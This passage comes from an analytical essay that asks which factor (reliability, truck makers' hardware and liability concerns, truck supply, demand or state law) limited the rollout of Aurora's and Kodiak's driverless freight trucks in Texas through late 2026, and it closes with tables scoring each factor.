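| Early October | 96% |

The October figure is from 新浪汽车's *KODIAK AI有望年底推出无人驾驶长途运输服务，自动驾驶就绪度指标跃升至96%* (2026). The share rose by 1.5 points a month between February and August, a rate that would have put completion in January 2027. Progress then sped up, and Kodiak kept to its plan to launch by the end of 2026. On 1 December, Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026) still described the highway debut as approaching. The measure counts easy and hard claims equally, and Kodiak decides when a claim is complete, so the last 4 percent may take longer than the trend suggests.

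It does allow a clean test, though. If reliability is what holds Kodiak back, drivers should leave the cabs within weeks of the company completing its safety case. If the share reaches 100 percent and the drivers stay, another limit remains. Kodiak has chosen to launch between Dallas and Houston, the same route Aurora started on, and WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026) reports that its trucks already complete the run from Lancaster, just south of Dallas, without intervention. This is limited evidence of reliability, because by the $3N$ rule even a hundred clean runs of 230 miles would show only that a truck needs help less than once in about 7,700 miles.

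Aurora's record is longer but still far too short to settle the matter by counting collisions or deaths. By June 2026 it had driven 440,000 driverless miles, and in April, at 370,000, it reported no collision that it attributed to its system. If there were none in the later miles either, the rate of such collisions is probably below one in 147,000 miles. Showing that the trucks cause no more deaths than the average vehicle would take 224 million miles without a death, or about five years for 200 trucks that each drive 225,000 miles a year. When Aurora judged its software ready in 2025, it relied on an argument based on tests and simulation, and a truck maker could disagree with that argument.

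### The person in the driver's seat

PACCAR, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, disagreed, or at least wanted more assurance. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote in May 2025 that PACCAR had asked for a person in the driver's seat because its truck contained certain prototype parts. He added that Aurora did not think the trucks needed this observer to operate safely. The observer was not there to drive, and Aurora kept counting these trips as driverless. In May 2026, for instance, Aurora announced that it had switched loads for the food distributor McLane to driverless operation, while Trucking Dive reported that the route ran with an observer on board.

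PACCAR's stated reason concerns hardware, but it may instead have worried about being sued if a truck with no one aboard killed someone, or not have wanted to go first. These three explanations lead to different predictions about PACCAR and Volvo, the truck makers that had not yet approved driverless running in mid-2026.

| Reading | What should bring approval | Which trucks the makers should approve |
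|---|---|---|
| Liability | A contract in which someone else agrees to pay for crashes | Old and new trucks alike, soon after the contract |
| Hardware | Production parts in place of prototypes | Only new trucks, as they come off the assembly line |
| Caution | Months of clean driving by another maker's trucks | Old and new trucks alike, once the record is long enough |

The two makers' actions fit the hardware reading best. Aurora's May 2026 letter describes PACCAR working with it on a launch that would install Aurora's third-generation equipment in a future PACCAR truck on PACCAR's own assembly lines. The letter gives no sign that PACCAR would release the existing trucks first. Volvo had built several Aurora-equipped trucks on a pilot line and planned to build hundreds in 2027, when it intends to take the drivers out.

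Caution explains Volvo's timing less well. On 29 July, Aurora (2026) gave the first quarter of 2027 as Volvo's date, only a week after news of its own launch, when the new trucks had almost no record to learn from. If Volvo postpones after a crash involving one of Aurora's other trucks, caution will look more important.

Liability is the hardest explanation to test because the contracts between Aurora and the truck makers are private. Makers that sell similar trucks in the same state face similar lawsuits, so liability alone should have led them to similar decisions. Instead, trucks based on the International LT run with no one in the cab, and PACCAR's don't. But different contracts could produce the same difference. The hardware explanation also overlaps with liability, since a maker worries about a prototype part partly because it may have to pay when the part fails.

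Aurora responded by finding another truck. Aurora (2025) announced that October that it would haul freight without the "partner-requested observer" in the second quarter of 2026, once it had closed a separate safety case for the new fleet. The trucks are International LTs, and Lockridge (2026) reports that the engineering company Roush fits them out. They entered service in July, about three weeks after the second quarter ended.

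Switching trucks to avoid needing an observer is costly, but a rough estimate shows why Aurora would pay for it. If an observer costs $40 an hour and the truck averages 50 miles an hour (both figures are invented), the observer costs 80 cents a mile. Aurora wants carriers that buy their own trucks to pay at least 85 cents a mile for the driving system, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), so the observer would use up almost all of that revenue. For a fleet driving 40,000 miles a month, observers would cost $32,000 a month, which is small next to the $159 million a quarter that Aurora spends on research. For 200 trucks, they would cost $36 million a year, against the $80 million a year that Aurora expects such a fleet to bring in. Aurora could bear the cost with a handful of trucks, but at a few hundred it would have become the main limit on deployment.

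Aurora's mileage suggests that it kept the first fleet small while it waited.

| Period | Driverless miles added | Miles a month | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | 20,000 | 7,000 | Daytime service on one route |
| August to early October 2025 | 80,000 | 35,000 | Night driving, more trucks |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 150,000 | 40,000 | Fort Worth to El Paso |
| February to April 2026 | 120,000 | 40,000 | From about three routes to ten |
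| May to June 2026 | 70,000 | 35,000 | Supervised runs to Oklahoma City |

The totals come from Aurora's letters, Paxton, and a law firm's briefing, Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments* (2025). The monthly figures are approximate. In the summer of 2025, better software raised output. Monthly miles grew fivefold after Aurora allowed night driving, although the fleet also grew from three trucks to five by October, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). In early 2026 the software opened seven more routes, but monthly miles stayed flat because Aurora didn't have the trucks to fill them.

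Forty thousand miles a month is very little. The trucks Aurora runs for the carrier Werner each average more than 4,000 miles a week, and at that rate two or three trucks would cover the total. Aurora had expected ten trucks by the end of 2025, and in May 2026 it wrote of a "leaner active fleet".

The observer may not be the only reason for this. The second-generation equipment costs at least 50 percent less than the first and should last a million miles, so Aurora had good reason not to build many first-generation trucks even if PACCAR had withdrawn its request. The July trucks removed the observer and introduced the cheaper equipment at the same time, so we can't separate the two causes. If PACCAR had approved its trucks in, say, January 2026, Aurora's next move would have let us separate them.

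### Trucks, orders and other states

By late 2026 Aurora could run trucks with no one aboard on ten routes, but it needed more trucks. It expected Roush to reach a rate of 1,000 a year in October. Three months at that rate would yield 250 trucks, more than the 200 or so driverless trucks Aurora wanted in operation by the end of the year. If Roush reached the rate a month late, the last two months would yield about 167, and Aurora would have to make up the rest from trucks built earlier. Customers had already reserved all 200 by July. The supply of trucks was therefore the most likely limit on deployment in the last quarter.

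If so, the effect on output should be easy to see. Two hundred trucks driving 225,000 miles a year each would cover 3.75 million miles a month, more than ninety times the pace of spring 2026. If Roush delivers the trucks and mileage does not rise accordingly, something else is the limit.

Aurora is already working on the supply of trucks beyond that. A supplier, AUMOVIO, is expanding a plant in New Braunfels, Texas, to make enough of the third generation of the equipment for tens of thousands of trucks, starting in the second half of 2027. FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027* reports that Volvo wants more than 300 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2027 and large-scale production from 2028. Fitting out finished trucks at Roush can put some on the road before the truck makers' own assembly lines are ready.

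Demand could be the next limit. Hirschbach, an Iowa carrier, signed a memorandum in April 2026 to own and operate 500 Aurora-equipped trucks, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028. Roush can build that many in six months, so if the deliveries are spread evenly, they will use a quarter of its annual capacity. Heavy Duty Trucking described the deal as non-binding, and in May Aurora expected to turn it into a final agreement later in the year.

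Aurora plans to sell much more than that. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Aurora expected revenue in 2027 to be 150 percent higher than late in 2026, which means $200 million if the starting point is the $80 million yearly rate. Aurora earns about $400,000 a year from a truck it runs itself, at just over $2 a mile, but would earn only about $190,000 from a truck a customer owns. Reaching $200 million would take an average of 500 trucks through the year if Aurora ran them all, and more than 800 if it ran 200 and carriers owned the rest. Starting from 200 trucks and adding 83 a month gives an average of about 700. To meet the forecast, Aurora would have to find customers for most of the trucks Roush can build, and Hirschbach alone is not enough.

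At the hypothetical $40 an hour, a human driver costs 80 cents a mile, slightly less than Aurora's subscription, so any gain from driverless trucks has to come from running them for more hours. A human-driven truck stops when its driver rests, while Aurora says its trucks can cover more than twice the usual distance in a year and so earn more than twice as much. Carriers with long, steady routes are therefore likely to sign up first, while those whose trucks spend much of the day at loading docks have little reason to.

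The move to carrier-owned trucks will also test liability in a new way. While Aurora runs the trucks, it holds the operating authority and carries the insurance. When Hirschbach owns them, its insurers will presumably have to price coverage for 500 driverless trucks, more than they have ever covered. If the final agreement stalls over who pays for a crash, insurance will have become the limit on deployment in 2027, though it was not a limit in 2026.

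Software still affects how much each truck can do. Four thousand miles a week is 80 hours of driving at 50 miles an hour, less than half the week. In the summer of 2026 Aurora was still testing weigh stations and refuelling with people on board, and Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Innovation Keeps on Trucking with Autonomous Freight Transport in North Texas* describes a trial in which truck-stop staff fill the tank while the truck steers itself in and out. Aurora also planned to extend driverless running to heavier rain and more complicated roadworks. Each of these improvements would let the same trucks drive more miles. So better reliability would increase output even where trucks are the main shortage, as in the weak-link model.

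Opening more states would add less. California's rules of April 2026 allowed companies to test heavy driverless trucks, and Aurora and Kodiak got the first permits in August. According to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, a safety driver must stay at the wheel, and trucks may not test on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations. The Teamsters union had asked a court on 5 August to repeal the rules, arguing that the state had not properly studied their economic impact or the risk to other road users. California's earlier ban had kept both companies from testing heavy trucks in the state for years, and Kodiak quickly put a handful to work around its Mountain View office once it was lifted. But lifting the ban did not change the number of driverless trucks on American roads in 2026.

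Even if California had allowed driverless trucks at once, it would probably have changed nothing. Aurora expects the market it can serve, including California, to reach 60 billion miles a year by 2028. A thousand trucks would drive 225 million miles a year, under 0.4 percent of that. While Roush's output limits the number of trucks, every truck sent to Los Angeles is one fewer in Texas, as with the single workshop that served two cities. California could still matter for demand. Aurora already runs from Fort Worth to Phoenix, and continuing to Los Angeles would make the trip longer, which increases the advantage of not having to stop for sleep. If carriers were holding back because the network ends in Arizona, their orders should rise as California gets closer to issuing driverless permits.

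### The five signs at three dates

The next table applies the five signs of a binding constraint to highway trucks in Texas. Each cell gives the answers for 2019, 2025 and late 2026, in that order. "Yes" means the sign is present, so the candidate looks binding by that test, and a question mark means the evidence is missing. Where Aurora and Kodiak differ, the table gives Aurora's answer.

| Candidate | High shadow price | Output moves | Costly bypass | Camels and hippos | Work piles up |
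|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | no, no, no | no, no, no | no, yes, ? | no, yes, yes | no, no, no |
| Reliability | ?, yes, yes | ?, yes, no | yes, ?, no | ?, yes, yes | ?, ?, ? |
| Liability | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, no |
| Hardware | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, ? | ?, yes, yes | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, yes |
| Demand | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, yes | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, no |

Law is the only row with an answer in nearly every column, because the dates of legal changes are public. Its three positive answers are weak evidence that law limits the pace of deployment. One comes from the rule on warning devices, which operators have to find some way around. The other two come from driverless freight appearing in Texas while California banned it. But Texas also has mild weather and a lot of freight, so Aurora would probably have started there anyway.

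In the reliability row, the "yes" for bypass in 2019 means that companies kept safety drivers in trucks that Texas would have let them run without them. The "no" for output in 2026 means that the new routes added no miles. Kodiak would have a "yes" for bypass in late 2026 because it still had drivers in its trucks on the highway.

The question marks for liability are the most important gap. The only firm answer is that Aurora's trucks were insured. The premiums, indemnities and terms between Aurora and the truck makers are private. The "yes" for demand is based on Aurora buying the first trucks itself and selling haulage. It may have done this because few carriers would yet risk buying the trucks, or equally because it wanted to control the early service.

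| Candidate | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Slack in Texas at all three dates | A company with finished trucks and a closed safety case that keeps its drivers until Texas gives permission |
| Reliability | Most likely binding in 2019, and until the launch of 2025 for Aurora; still binding for Kodiak's highway service in late 2026 | For Kodiak, a completed safety case followed by months with drivers still on board |
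| Liability | Unproven; possibly part of the reason for the observer | A truck maker that approves its existing trucks, unchanged, right after a new contract on who pays for crashes |
| Hardware | Most likely binding for Aurora from May 2025 to late 2026 | Roush building 80 trucks a month while Aurora's mileage stays flat |
| Demand | Slack in late 2026, a likely next limit in 2027 | To bind sooner: finished trucks without customers, or prices well below Aurora's targets |

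The verdict on hardware combines two shortages, first of trucks whose maker would let them run with nobody inside, and later of finished trucks in general. If PACCAR's real concern was liability, the first shortage belongs in the row above, and hardware became the limit only in July 2026.
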